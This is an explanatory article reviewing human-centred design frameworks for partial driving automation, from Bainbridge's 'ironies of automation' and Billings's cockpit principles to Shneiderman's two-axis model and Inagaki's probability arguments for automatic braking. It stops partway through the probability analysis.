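# Human-centred design frameworks for driving automation: what they propose and how well they work

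## What does "human-centred" mean for a car that does part of the driving?

Human-centred design frameworks for driving automation are sets of principles that help engineers divide the work of driving between a person and a machine. They aim to fit this division to what people can and cannot do, and they apply to cars in which a human driver still has a role. The best known began in aviation, where designers had to decide how much an autopilot should do and how much to leave to the pilot.

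Driving consists of three constantly overlapping jobs: steering, controlling speed and watching the road. Watching the road means noticing signs, pedestrians and other vehicles, predicting how the pedestrians and vehicles will move, and choosing a response. Machines can now handle steering and speed for long stretches of motorway. But a car that steers correctly nearly all the time still needs somebody to notice when it is about to steer wrongly, and in most cars now on sale that is the driver.

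Many new cars have at least one driving automation system, which steers, brakes or accelerates for the driver, either continuously or in an emergency. Automatic emergency braking uses a camera or radar to detect a vehicle or pedestrian ahead, and brakes if the driver has not reacted. Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and slows the car to keep a gap behind the vehicle in front. Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Hands-off highway systems, such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, combine cruise control and lane centring on mapped motorways. They let the driver let go of the wheel, while a camera checks that the driver's eyes stay on the road.

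The engineering body SAE International issued a scale for such equipment, standard J3016, in 2014 and has revised it since. It runs from 0 to 5. For the driver, the levels come down to this:

- Level 0: the driver does all the driving. Warnings and automatic emergency braking belong here, because they act only for a moment.
- Level 1, driver assistance: the system steers or controls speed. The driver does the other and watches the road.
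- Level 2, partial automation: the system steers and controls speed. The driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to step in without any warning.
- Level 3, conditional automation: the system does all the driving in set conditions. The driver may stop watching but must take over on request.
- Level 4, high automation: the system does all the driving in set conditions and deals with its own failures there. Nobody has to stand by.
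- Level 5, full automation: the system drives wherever a person could.

Hands-off highway systems are still Level 2 because the driver has to spot trouble. At Level 3, the system has to spot it and ask the driver to take over. Some researchers think the scale is a poor guide for designers, but it is the field's common vocabulary.

### Why helping a driver can hurt

Automating part of a driver's work sometimes makes driving safer, but it can also do harm. The classic argument for why comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants where a few people in a control room look after largely automatic machinery. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers who think of the operator as unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. In practice, that means monitoring the automatic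 system and taking over when it fails, and people are badly placed to do either.

Taking over needs skill, and skill fades without use. An operator who was once good at controlling the plant by hand may, after a long time monitoring, overcorrect like a beginner and send the process into oscillation. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator takes over, so the situation calls for better control than normal. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to act at once decides on minimal information. Similarly, a driver who looks up from a phone because the car has begun to drift does not know whether the next lane is free.

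Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge drew on Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, published in 1950, to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators write a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Drivers can likewise rest a hand on the wheel without looking at the road. There is also a logical problem, because the company installed the automatic system to do the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check that it is doing the job properly.

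Bainbridge had no data on drivers, and more happens on a road than in a quiet control room. But a Level 2 driver has to watch both the traffic, which changes every second, and the system, whose mistakes may be months apart. Her argument casts doubt on whether drivers will stay alert to those mistakes. She also wrote that a failure that develops within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, and that if nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Partial automation at motorway speed, with the driver as the only backup, is hard to reconcile with that advice.

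She also cited an experiment by Ephrath and Young in which people performed a single simple control task better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. She took this to mean that help is best used when workload is high. Hands-off driving systems, however, mostly offer help on motorways, where workload is low.

The last of her ironies is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person. Buyers of cars with lane centring usually get a manual rather than training. Lee and Seppelt argue similarly in *Human Factors in Automation Design* that the role of people becomes more important as automation becomes more powerful, and that designers who ignore the operator produce new and more catastrophic failures.

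Researchers have since named several problems that arise when people drive with automation. A driver who has stopped following the situation is *out of the loop* and is slow to regain control, like the phone user above. A *mental model* is the driver's own picture of what the system can do and what it is doing. A driver who believes that adaptive cruise control will always stop for a stationary car has a wrong mental model, because many versions will not. *Mode confusion* means believing that the system is in one state when it is in another, as when a driver touches the brake, which switches cruise control off, and then waits for the car to slow down behind a lorry. *Overtrust* is relying on the system for more than it can do, for instance by leaving a sharp bend to lane centring that cannot steer through it. Distrust is the opposite mistake, and calibrated trust matches what the system can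 do. *Behavioural adaptation* is a change in how people drive once they have a system. A driver who follows more closely because the car has emergency braking loses some of the safety that the braking was meant to add.

Adaptive cruise control shows how these faults worsen one another. Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, has done much to bring the aviation ideas to cars. *Design of human–machine interactions in light of domain-dependence of human-centered automation* (Inagaki, 2006) describes two cases. In one, the vehicle ahead slows down and the driver expects the car to slow too, but it speeds up because the sensor is tracking a faster vehicle in the next lane. The dashboard symbol shows that the system is following a vehicle, but not which one. In the other, a vehicle cuts in and the driver sees it, but the sensor misses it and the car accelerates towards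 the vehicle beyond.

Training does not reliably prevent drivers from misunderstanding what the automation is doing. Inagaki and Kunioka ran an experiment on a desktop driving simulator in which people had to work out from their own mental models what the cruise control was doing. Even after training and practice, they continued to lose track of its state and be surprised by it. Unlike cars on sale, the simulator displayed nothing about the system's state, so the experiment is better evidence that faulty mental models can persist than of how often real drivers get confused.

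### Billings's principles for the cockpit

Airlines met these problems before carmakers did. By 1991, highly automated airliners with a crew of two had been flying for ten years, and accident rates in American air transport had stayed level or fallen. Ground proximity warnings were a clear success. After transport aircraft began using them in 1975, crashes in which a crew flew a sound aircraft into the ground declined sharply. But a different kind of accident was appearing. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) collected cases in which problems arose from the interaction between the crew and the automation. Billings worked at NASA's Ames Research Center and had spent 35 years around pilots, air traffic controllers and manufacturers.

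Two of the cases were take-off accidents, at Detroit and Dallas. The crews had apparently not checked that their aircraft were correctly set up, and the automatic device that should have warned them did not work. Engineers had fitted such devices as a backup to the crew's own checks. Billings found from incident reports that after the devices had worked reliably for a long time, pilots came to wait for the alarm instead. A driver who brakes only when the collision warning sounds is also using a backup as the main safeguard.

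In another case, in 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in its outer right engine at 41,000 feet off San Francisco. The autopilot kept the aircraft straight by lowering the left wing. The crew, busy with the falling airspeed, did not realise how close the autopilot was to its limits. When the captain switched it off to fly by hand, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived, and he regained control only at 9,500 feet. Bainbridge had warned two years earlier that automatic control can hide a failure by correcting for it until the failure is too large to correct, and argued that automatic systems should therefore fail obviously.

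In 1989 the American airlines' trade association complained of the "lack of a scientifically based philosophy of automation", and Billings set out to supply one. He defined human-centred automation as automation that works cooperatively with human operators towards stated goals. It is a tool, perhaps a clever one, and its user remains responsible for directing it. The definition excludes fully robotic systems because humans have no critical role in them once the design is finished.

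The principles start from the premise that the pilot bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight, and so must be in command. To command effectively, the pilot must be involved, with an active part in either flying the aircraft or managing whatever is flying it. To be involved, the pilot must be continuously informed about the state and progress of the flight. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automated systems, because they fail, and their computers are likely to fail in unpredicted ways. The systems must therefore be predictable. A pilot recognises a fault by comparing what a system does with a mental model of what it normally does, and cannot form a reliable model of an erratic system.

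Two further principles cover monitoring of the pilot and shared intent. The automation must be able to monitor the pilot, since people fail too. Each party must also know what the other intends, because nobody can check an action without knowing its purpose. A later version of the list, which Inagaki takes from Billings's 1997 book and from the International Civil Aviation Organization, adds that designers should automate a function only for a good reason, and that automation should be simple to learn and operate.

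Billings argued for keeping a person in the cockpit because people can pick out signals in noise, reason under uncertainty and cope with failures that no designer foresaw, such as the engine failure that crippled a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes a related criticism of the field itself, that engineers tend to treat the variability of human performance as a liability to be controlled through training, procedures and automation, when few of those remedies would work without it. Computers have improved greatly since 1991, though, so an argument based on what they cannot do needs regular checking. Billings's other reason, responsibility, does not become outdated in the same way.

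Billings's 1997 book *Aviation Automation* traced the accidents to automation that was complex, closely coupled, autonomous and opaque, and held that other fast-moving fields had the same problems. Adaptive cruise control and lane centring have since given ordinary drivers a small version of the airline pilot's job, supervising a machine that does the handling. Most of the principles apply easily to cars. To be informed, the driver needs to see which vehicle the cruise control is following. A camera that checks where the driver is looking lets the automation monitor the human. The turn signal shows what the driver intends, and lane centring that ignores it will steer against a driver who is changing lanes on purpose.

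### A trained pilot and an untrained driver

The first principle, that the human must be in command, is harder to apply to cars than to aircraft, and Inagaki gives two reasons. One is the quality of the operator. Airlines train their pilots thoroughly and continually, but private motorists may have an incomplete or incorrect idea of what their car's systems do, and designers have to assume this. Pilots also work with a second pilot and controllers on the ground, whereas many drivers are alone.

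The other reason is time. A pilot at cruising height can often spend minutes on a fault. Even collision warnings leave a pilot some room:

| Warning | Time left when it sounds |
|---|---|
| Ground proximity, caution | about 40 to 60 seconds |
| Ground proximity, warning | about 20 to 30 seconds |
| Collision with another aircraft | 15 to 35 seconds |
| Collision with the vehicle ahead, in a car | at most a few seconds |

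A pilot told to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft should respond within five seconds, which leaves time to take in the situation and judge whether the warning is sound. A driver has to see, decide and brake in less time.

Inagaki supports the point with Japanese accident data. Investigators examined 359 head-on and rear-end collisions from 1993 to 2001 for which they had detailed records of speed and position. The driver neither braked nor steered in 37.9% of them, only braked in 42.6%, only steered in 5.6%, and did both in 13.9%. These figures show how often drivers did nothing in these collisions, but not how often they fail to react in general, because the sample leaves out everyone who reacted in time to avoid a crash.

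Pilots sometimes have as little time to react as drivers do. If an engine fails during the take-off run, the crew has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, decide whether to stop and begin stopping, according to Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003). The rule is to stop below a certain speed and carry on above it. Yet in an American study of aircraft that ran off the runway after a rejected take-off between 1959 and 1990, 58% of the accidents followed from a decision to stop when the aircraft was already too fast. Highly trained crews with a clear rule still made the wrong choice when they had almost no time. Driving differs because such moments are an ordinary hazard and drivers have not rehearsed for them.

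Inagaki concludes that human-centred automation has to be worked out separately for each mode of transport. Taken literally, Billings's first principle rules out automatic emergency braking, because the car brakes without an order from the driver. Whether the driver must still have final authority is the most disputed question in the field.

### Sheridan's challenge

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had a more basic doubt about whether people who used the phrase meant the same thing by it. In *Human centered automation: oxymoron or common sense?*, Sheridan (1995) noted that the idea was fashionable in many settings but that its precise meaning was "not well or commonly understood". He added that its supporters cast the human as monitor, supervisor and backup, roles in which people may not perform well. By 2002 he had distinguished ten meanings of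 the phrase and argued that some contradict one another.

Two reports from the US National Research Council bear this out. *Flight to the Future* (1997), by an expert panel on air traffic control, adopted Billings's definition. It described the human as important to the system partly to monitor the automation and step in when it fails. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) defined human-centred automation differently. In that report, designers should choose what to automate so as to compensate for human weaknesses and exploit human strengths, then involve users in development and test the result with people in realistic simulations. The first weakness it listed was monitoring for rare, unexpected events. The two reports therefore conflict when applied to a Level 2 car, because the first makes the driver responsible for monitoring, a task that the second lists among those where people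 need a machine's help.

Other uses of the term are looser. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of the American aviation regulator's design standard, distinguishes automation that supports its users from automation that exists only because the technology is available. Few designers would put their own work in the second group. In the car industry the term often refers to a design process. Giacomin's *Why automation puts an even bigger emphasis on humans* lists its methods as invented typical customers, maps of a customer's journey and trials with prospective users. The goal is an enjoyable experience, which carmakers now use to set their products apart. A driver may well enjoy a system that allows long periods of inattention, but such a system would violate Billings's second principle, involvement.

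Giving each task to whoever does it better, the driver or the car, does not settle the question either. Inagaki quotes Sheridan's objection that this comparison needs situation-specific data that are mostly unavailable. The standard list of what people and machines each do best dates from 1951, and Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, called it "well out of date".

Defenders of human-centred design can answer the charge of vagueness by pointing out that Billings's version is fairly exact, though the phrase has spread too widely. An engineer can check whether a driver knows which vehicle the cruise control is following, or can predict when lane centring will disengage. Defenders can answer the worry about people as monitors by noting that Billings asked for an active operator rather than a passive observer, and for automation that monitors the human in return. This second reply is weaker for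 cars, because partial automation takes over steering and pedal control, which did most to keep the driver active.

The strongest defence of human authority concerns responsibility. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker recalls Billings's argument that society will ultimately hold air traffic controllers responsible, and that nobody can fairly answer for something over which they lack full authority. Inagaki's Japanese text *人間中心の自動化* ("Human-centred automation"; 稲垣, 2018) adds a practical argument that a pilot who had to ask permission before acting to prevent an accident would act too late. Both arguments assume that the person has the time and skill to use that authority, and a driver with two seconds left has little chance to do so.

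Sheridan never proposed removing people from automated systems. Andrew's (2003) review of his 2002 book, *Humans and Automation*, reports that the book leaves open when a person should be able to override an automatic system and when the system should override the person. *Automation*, a short undated essay by Sheridan, maintains that people and machines working together do better than either alone. It divides the human supervisor's work into six parts: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Sheridan thought it was still difficult to say what the proper human role was in each setting. Several trained people can share the six tasks over a shift in a plant or an airliner, but the driver of a partly automated car has them all and may have to switch from monitoring to intervening before the next bend.

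## How do frameworks decide what the driver does and what the car does?

A designer who wants to keep the driver in command still has to settle which tasks go to the driver and which to the car. The best-known tool for this is a scale of computer authority that Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 for remotely operated undersea machines. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reprints the version that most engineers know, which comes to this:

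1. The person does everything without help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
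10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

Engineers could build the same feature, such as overtaking on a motorway, at several of these levels. At level 4, the car suggests a lane change and the driver steers. At level 5, it changes lanes once the driver accepts, and at level 6, it changes lanes unless the driver cancels. The sensors and steering motor could be identical in all three versions.

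A single number suits some devices badly, because a device can do a great deal of sensing and no acting. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split the work into four stages: taking in information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from low to high. Banks (2016), in *Human Factors Considerations in the Design and Development of Highly Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Southampton, divides driving more finely into seven functions and sorts 18 car systems by who performs each one. Three of them look like this when her results are folded back into the four stages:

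| | Blind-spot warning | Adaptive cruise control | Automatic emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking in information | High, for the next lane | High, for the road ahead | High, for the road ahead |
| Analysing it | Low: it detects a vehicle, and the driver judges whether it matters | High, for speed and gap | High, for the risk of collision |
| Deciding | None | High, within the speed and gap the driver has set | High |
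| Acting | None | High | High, though the driver may brake too |
| Place on the ten-point scale | Between 1 and 2 | 7 | 6 or 7 |
| SAE level | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The blind-spot warning does not fit the ten-point scale. Level 1 means the system gives the driver no help, but a lamp in the door mirror gives some. Level 2 means the system offers the driver options, which the lamp does not do. The four stages describe the warning easily.

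Emergency braking is also hard to classify. If the car warns the driver before it brakes, the driver has a limited time to veto the braking, which is roughly level 6. In the version Banks built for a simulator, the warning came 2.2 seconds before impact at 50 km/h and the brakes came on about half a second later. Few drivers can react in that time, so in practice the system works at level 7.

Both tools describe cruise control and emergency braking in almost the same way, yet the two systems make very different demands on the driver. Cruise control may run for hours while the driver's attention drifts, whereas emergency braking acts for a second or two, perhaps once in the life of the car. The SAE levels do reflect this difference, but they put emergency braking in the same class as a warning lamp.

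### What the SAE levels leave out

In *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), Marc Canellas and Rachel Haga, who had studied automation in aviation and the military, argue that the SAE levels are dangerous. They begin with Walter Huang, who died in March 2018 when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. Tesla said that Huang knew its Autopilot system was imperfect, and that the crash could only have happened if he was not paying attention. Canellas and Haga answer that such crashes are foreseeable and follow from the way Level 2 divides the work between driver and car.

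Besides watching the road, a Level 2 driver has to supervise the system, decide when it is appropriate to use it, and take over the whole driving task immediately when necessary. Canellas and Haga identify this as the leftover work that Bainbridge warned about. They compare the driver to a member of a two-person team whose partner has the only instructions and may stop working without notice. In this team, the driver takes all the blame if the job goes wrong.

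They also object to how a car gets its level. SAE states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and reflect what the manufacturer intended. A Level 2 label therefore means that the manufacturer expects the driver to watch the road. It isn't evidence that drivers do so, or that anyone could for three hours on an empty motorway. A car that tracks the driver's eyes with a camera can have the same label as a car with no driver monitoring.

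The defence of J3016 is that it was only ever a vocabulary. SAE says that the scale "is not a specification and imposes no requirements". Sheridan wrote in 2018 that he had never meant his own levels as "a prescription for designing automation", though he added that the levels used for cars did not suit their context. The defence has some force, because renaming the levels would not have changed Huang's car, and J3016 does not stop a carmaker from building a Level 2 car with excellent driver monitoring. Canellas and Haga also draw most of their evidence from aviation and laboratory work on monitoring, and do not show that the scale itself led any carmaker to a worse design.

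But a vocabulary of automation levels can influence design decisions once people treat the levels as steps to progress through. Van Nes, Christoph and van Schagen (2025), in *How to navigate the intermediate levels of vehicle automation?*, argue that technological readiness still drives the move from one level to the next, when that move should start from what drivers need and can do. Regulation can also influence which level a manufacturer chooses. Canellas and Haga note that, when they wrote, Level 2 was the highest level that many American states allowed without formal regulation. A manufacturer that assigns its own level then has a reason to leave monitoring to the driver, whether or not the driver can do it.

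A deeper objection applies to any method that assigns tasks one at a time. Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that automating a task transforms the job, while these methods assume the rest of the job stays the same. The engineer John Lee, whom Canellas and Haga quote, made the same point about cars in 2018, writing that these task assignments "create new functions for the people who are left to manage the automation".

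Lane centring, for example, is meant to relieve the driver of steering, but the driver now has to check that the system is on, notice when the lane markings are too worn for the camera, and judge whether a twitch of the wheel is a correction or a fault. The driver must still watch the road, which has become harder because small steering corrections used to give the driver a reason to look. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens did tell designers to judge each choice by its effect on the operator's performance, so the objection applies more to the SAE levels than to their model. Still, none of these scales helps a designer predict the new work.

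### Treating control and automation as separate questions

Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, criticises placing automation and human control on a single line. On both the ten-point scale and the SAE scale, more automation means less human control. He replaces the line with a chart that has separate axes for automation and human control, so a device can be high on both.

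Airbags and anti-lock brakes belong in the corner of the chart with high automation and low human control, because nobody has time to intervene. A bicycle has high human control and little automation, and a mousetrap has little of either. Shneiderman usually aims for the corner where both are high, and his model for it is the phone camera. The camera sets focus and exposure and steadies the image, while the user sees a preview and can touch the screen to move the focus.

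Shneiderman also warns against too much automation or too much human control. His example of too much automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had a flight-control system that the manual did not describe and that pilots had not learned to override. His example of too much human control is a car that lets a drunk driver start it, which a breath-test lock would prevent. He places the car of 1980 at modest automation and high human control, and the self-driving car of 2020 at high automation and inadequate human control. He hopes that cars will combine high automation with high human control by 2040.

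A designer using this scheme would ask how much control the driver has over each feature, rather than which level of automation the car should have. Under Shneiderman's principles, adaptive cruise control would continuously display important information, such as the vehicle that the car is following. It would also let the driver make small, reversible adjustments to speed and gap, and respond clearly to each command. For emergency braking, the designer would accept that the driver has little control and focus on testing the system before sale and monitoring it afterwards.

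Shneiderman reports no test of the scheme and supports it with examples of successful products. Most of these, such as lifts, thermostats and cameras, are easier cases than a car. A badly focused photograph harms nobody and can be retaken. The scheme is also hard to apply to the systems that cause concern. A driver using lane centring can override it at any moment, which looks like high control, but a driver who has stopped watching will not do so. Shneiderman has no measure that would settle which corner of the scheme the car belongs in, and he calls for research on objective measures of control and autonomy. He also lists how to stay vigilant when there is little to do as an open question.

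### Counting what the driver still has to do

In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) at Delft University of Technology tried to quantify the driver's share of the task. They used the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's 1983 distinction between three kinds of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour, such as holding a lane, runs without conscious attention. Rule-based behaviour, such as giving way at a junction, follows a stored rule. Knowledge-based behaviour, such as working out what to do when the car begins to slide, is reasoning through an unfamiliar situation.

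Their baseline was a European driver who had just passed the test. They took 128 skills from a European working group on driving tests and 254 rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. For knowledge-based behaviour no ready list existed, so they assembled 65 items from advanced driving courses. Then they worked out how many of each the driver would still need at every SAE level:

| Required of the driver | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
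|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 128 | 114–127 | 114 | 43–114 |
| Rules | 254 | 250–255 | 250 | 66–250 |
| Knowledge-based behaviours | 65 | 65–81 | 81 | 34–81 |

The ranges at Level 3 are wide because what the driver needs depends on where the system works. If it drives only in traffic jams, the driver needs nearly everything that a Level 2 driver needs. If it drives almost anywhere, many of those needs no longer apply.

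At Level 2, automation removes 14 skills and 4 rules but adds 16 knowledge-based behaviours, such as cooperating with the system and understanding which tasks belong to whom. The total falls only from 447 to 445. This illustrates Dekker and Woods's objection, because the work has changed in kind far more than it has shrunk, and the added behaviours require conscious thought.

Heikoop and colleagues stress a mismatch at takeover. Up to Level 3, the driver is the fallback and needs every skill on the Level 0 list. But after months of using a capable Level 3 system, a driver may have practised only about a third of those skills. The rest will have decayed, so the driver must think through actions that used to be automatic, with little time to do so. Heikoop and colleagues call the driver's role as emergency fallback "misplaced".

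They judge the result by *meaningful human control*, an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons that has two conditions. The system must respond to human reasons for acting, and at least one person must understand what it can really do and accept moral responsibility for it. They conclude that drivers meet the second condition less and less as automation increases, and that designers or control-room operators may meet it better.

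A designer following this framework would list what each new feature demands of the driver as well as what it takes away, and would drop or redesign any feature whose demands a newly qualified driver could not meet. The order of automation would also change. Carmakers began with keeping speed and lane position, which people do well, whereas Heikoop and colleagues would begin with tasks people do badly, such as parallel parking and reversing. They worry that tasks that are hard for people are also hard to program, though parking is a poor example, since automated parking was already on sale when they wrote.

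The authors describe the framework as not empirically tested. The counts are also crude because every item has the same weight, so checking the oil counts as much as merging into fast traffic. The figures for Level 3 and above are estimates, and those for Levels 1 and 2 rest partly on inference, because the authors found almost no research on how automation affects driving skills as a whole. The counts are good evidence that driving becomes harder at Level 2, but not of how much harder.

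### Treating driver and car as one system

Banks instead analyses the driver and car as one system. She borrows *distributed cognition* from Edwin Hutchins, who studied how crews navigate ships and fly airliners. In this view, the thinking a task requires is spread over people and their equipment, so researchers should study how information travels between them rather than what happens in one person's mind. In a car, the radar, warning chime, brake controller and driver each hold some of the information.

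Her Systems Design Framework turns this into six steps. The designer chooses a concept, fills in a table of who performs each function, and draws a diagram of every message and decision that passes between driver and car in a particular event. The designer then tests the design with real drivers, lists the weaknesses the trials reveal, and proposes fixes, after which the cycle can begin again.

The diagrams can expose problems before anyone builds the system. Banks diagrammed the case of a pedestrian stepping into the road at four degrees of automation. Adding a collision warning gives the driver more to do, because they must hear the sound, work out what it means and decide whether it is valid, as well as search for the hazard as usual. The sound also doesn't indicate where the pedestrian is.

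Of the three alternatives, only this framework has been tested with drivers. In a simulator, 48 people drove at about 50 km/h in four conditions: unaided, with a warning only, with automatic braking after a warning, and with automatic braking without a warning. Each drive included five emergencies with pedestrians, or 240 per condition, and the simulation paused after each one so drivers could explain what they had been thinking.

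Drivers hit the pedestrian in 19.6% of emergencies unaided, 17.1% with a warning alone, 2.9% with a warning and automatic braking, and 2.5% with automatic braking alone. (Banks's chart labels these as shares of drivers, but the figures are consistent only with shares of the 240 emergencies.) The drop with automatic braking is to be expected, because Banks had programmed the brakes to come on in every emergency.

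The more useful result is that drivers braked before the car in 57.1% of emergencies when the system gave no warning, but in only 34.2% when it did. Drivers with the warning also made more comments about having failed to see the pedestrian (69 against 21). Some had decided to wait, and one said, "I tested the technology." The warning seems to have encouraged drivers to rely on the car to look for hazards, much as Billings's pilots came to wait for the take-off alarm. It did alert some drivers who had missed the hazard, so Banks does not rule it out. These drivers knew they were in a simulator and that the system would act every time, which probably made them more willing to wait.

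Banks also concluded that automation weakens the links between the steps of a driver's decision, such as noticing a threat and choosing a response. She measured density, the share of all possible links between steps that appear in what drivers said. It fell from 0.74 in unaided driving to between 0.47 and 0.60 with automation. Part of that fall occurred because the analysis of aided driving included two extra steps, recognising the automation and relying on it, which increased the number of possible links. The number of different links that drivers made rose from 31 to between 34 and 43.

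Her last trial applied the framework to a real prototype. On the M40 motorway in England, 32 employees of the company that sponsored the research drove a car that kept its speed and lane and suggested overtaking, which it carried out if the driver accepted. This design, level 5 on the ten-point scale, was meant to keep the driver involved, but it only partly succeeded. Drivers were told to stay in control throughout, but they took their hands off the wheel in 41 of 96 manoeuvres. Seven needed prompting to take the wheel back after a system warning. In three cases the car crossed two lanes instead of one because the driver had misused the controls. Drivers trusted the automated car less than they trusted manual driving.

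A design process should find faults like these before a car goes on sale, and Banks used them to recommend changes. But neither trial compared a system designed with the framework against one designed without it, so although the trials show that the method can find faults, they don't show that it produces safer cars than ordinary development. The framework would mainly change the early stages of design. Designers would map what passes between driver and car before settling on the hardware, and would ask drivers why they acted as they did as well as measuring how fast they braked.

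### Dividing the work minute by minute

All these methods describe a feature or a car, but conditions change within a trip, as when rain blinds a sensor or the driver grows tired. Van Nes and colleagues therefore propose the Driver/Automation Fitness Plane, a chart with the driver's current fitness to drive on one axis and the automation's on the other. It grew out of MEDIATOR, a project that the European Commission co-funded from 2019 to 2023.

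If both the driver and the automation are fit to drive, the driver can choose who drives. If heavy rain degrades the sensors, the driver should take over. If the driver is distracted or drowsy, the automation should take control or offer to. If neither is fit, the car should come to a safe stop, but the framework treats this as a failure of planning. Ideally, the car predicts trouble and acts early, for instance by giving a bored driver something to do before boredom turns into fatigue.

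A designer would have to measure both kinds of fitness continuously, which is much more work than assigning a level once. The article offers the plane as a concept and does not test it. The plane also suits some cars better than others. The automation in a Level 2 car can steer and brake but cannot be relied on to spot every hazard, so it is never fit to drive alone. If the driver picks up a phone, giving the car more of the driving would be the wrong response.

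## Who should have the final say when driver and car disagree?

The chart by van Nes and colleagues assigns the driving to one party when the other is unfit. It does not cover conflicts between a fit driver and a working system, such as when a driver who is awake, sober and holding the wheel starts to change lanes just as the car's radar detects a vehicle coming from behind. Under Billings's first principle, the driver prevails, so the car may warn but must not block the steering. Inagaki has argued since the 1990s that this principle does not always hold, and that a car must sometimes act without the driver's consent.

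Traffic law is closer to Billings's position. Article 13.1 of the 1968 United Nations Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances". *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) accepted that systems that only warn drivers are fully compatible with this rule, but that systems that brake or steer on their own are not. Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, which industry, universities and government have run together since 1991, adopted a guideline that drivers should be able to override a system while it is acting.

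### Why a car may have to act unasked

Inagaki (2006) argues for an exception to Billings's first principle because drivers lack training and time. The paper compares two designs of pre-crash system. Both warn the driver and tighten the seat belts, but only one then brakes if the driver is late in responding. With the warning-only design, a driver who does not respond will crash. Inagaki therefore defends the braking design, even though it violates the principle.

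Inagaki and Furukawa compared such designs in a 2004 computer simulation. They modelled a driver who was using adaptive cruise control when the vehicle ahead braked harder than the cruise control could match. The driver's alertness moved between five states, from sluggish to overexcited. In one version the car only sounded an alert. In another it sounded the alert, waited a set time for the driver to respond, and then braked. In the third it sounded the alert and braked at the same moment. Over 3,000 runs, the alert alone led to significantly more rear-end collisions than either braking version, and simultaneous braking led to none. On quiet drives the modelled driver came to rely on the cruise control and lost vigilance, so the alert often came too late to help. No real drivers took part, so the result depends on how fast the researchers assumed alertness would fade.

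At level 6 of the ten-point scale of computer authority, the computer gives the person time to veto an action before carrying it out. In a car, that wait can use up the distance needed for braking. The scale had no level for braking at the moment of the alert, so Inagaki and colleagues added level 6.5, at which the computer acts as it tells the person what it is going to do.

Inagaki calls such differences between modes of transport domain-dependence, but his own aviation examples suggest that the time available matters more than the domain. One ground-collision system for combat aircraft warns the pilot to pull up, takes over if the pilot does not respond, and returns control once the terrain is no longer a threat. In Inagaki's probability model of an engine failure during take-off, the pilot should decide whether to go or abort at speeds far below the point of no return, but the computer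 should decide close to that point if the pilot might hesitate. In a flight simulator, people who made the decision themselves sometimes overran the runway, even when the display showed them which to do. Nobody overran it when the computer could take over. If time does matter more than the domain, pilots also need a machine that can act without being asked when there are only seconds to respond.

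Drivers' lack of training supports Inagaki's position less clearly. An untrained driver is less likely to choose the right manoeuvre in two seconds, but also less likely to understand why the car has braked or the wheel has gone stiff, and so more likely to resist the intervention.

Billings wrote in 1992 that, "except in pre-defined situations", automation "should never assume command". Inagaki pointed out in 2006 that nobody had yet made clear what those situations were.

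### What the probabilities show

In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) used probability theory to try to answer part of this question. They reasoned that, at any moment, a situation requires some actions, permits others and rules out the rest. A driver can therefore go wrong by omitting a required action, such as braking when the vehicle ahead slows sharply, or by taking one that is ruled out, such as moving into a lane where a faster vehicle is approaching. For each type of error, they asked whether the car should warn the driver or act itself.

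If the computer never made mistakes, it should obviously act, because drivers ignore some warnings and need time to interpret the rest. Inagaki and Sheridan therefore let it make two kinds of mistake, misreading the traffic and misreading the driver. In the braking case, U stands for an unsafe situation, S for a safe one and NA for a driver who is taking no action. Quotation marks show what the computer has concluded, so P("U"|U) is the probability that it classifies an unsafe situation as unsafe. It helps only if it concludes that the situation is unsafe and that the driver is not braking. Assuming that the two kinds of mistake are independent, the chance of preventing an accident when the driver has failed to brake is:

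- with a warning: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(driver brakes after the warning)
- with automatic braking: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

In an invented example, the computer recognises 95% of unsafe situations and 99% of failures to brake, and 70% of drivers respond to a warning in time. The warning then prevents 66 accidents in 100, and automatic braking prevents 94. Whatever the figures, the warning can never prevent more accidents than automatic braking, because it relies on the same detection and also needs the driver to respond in time.

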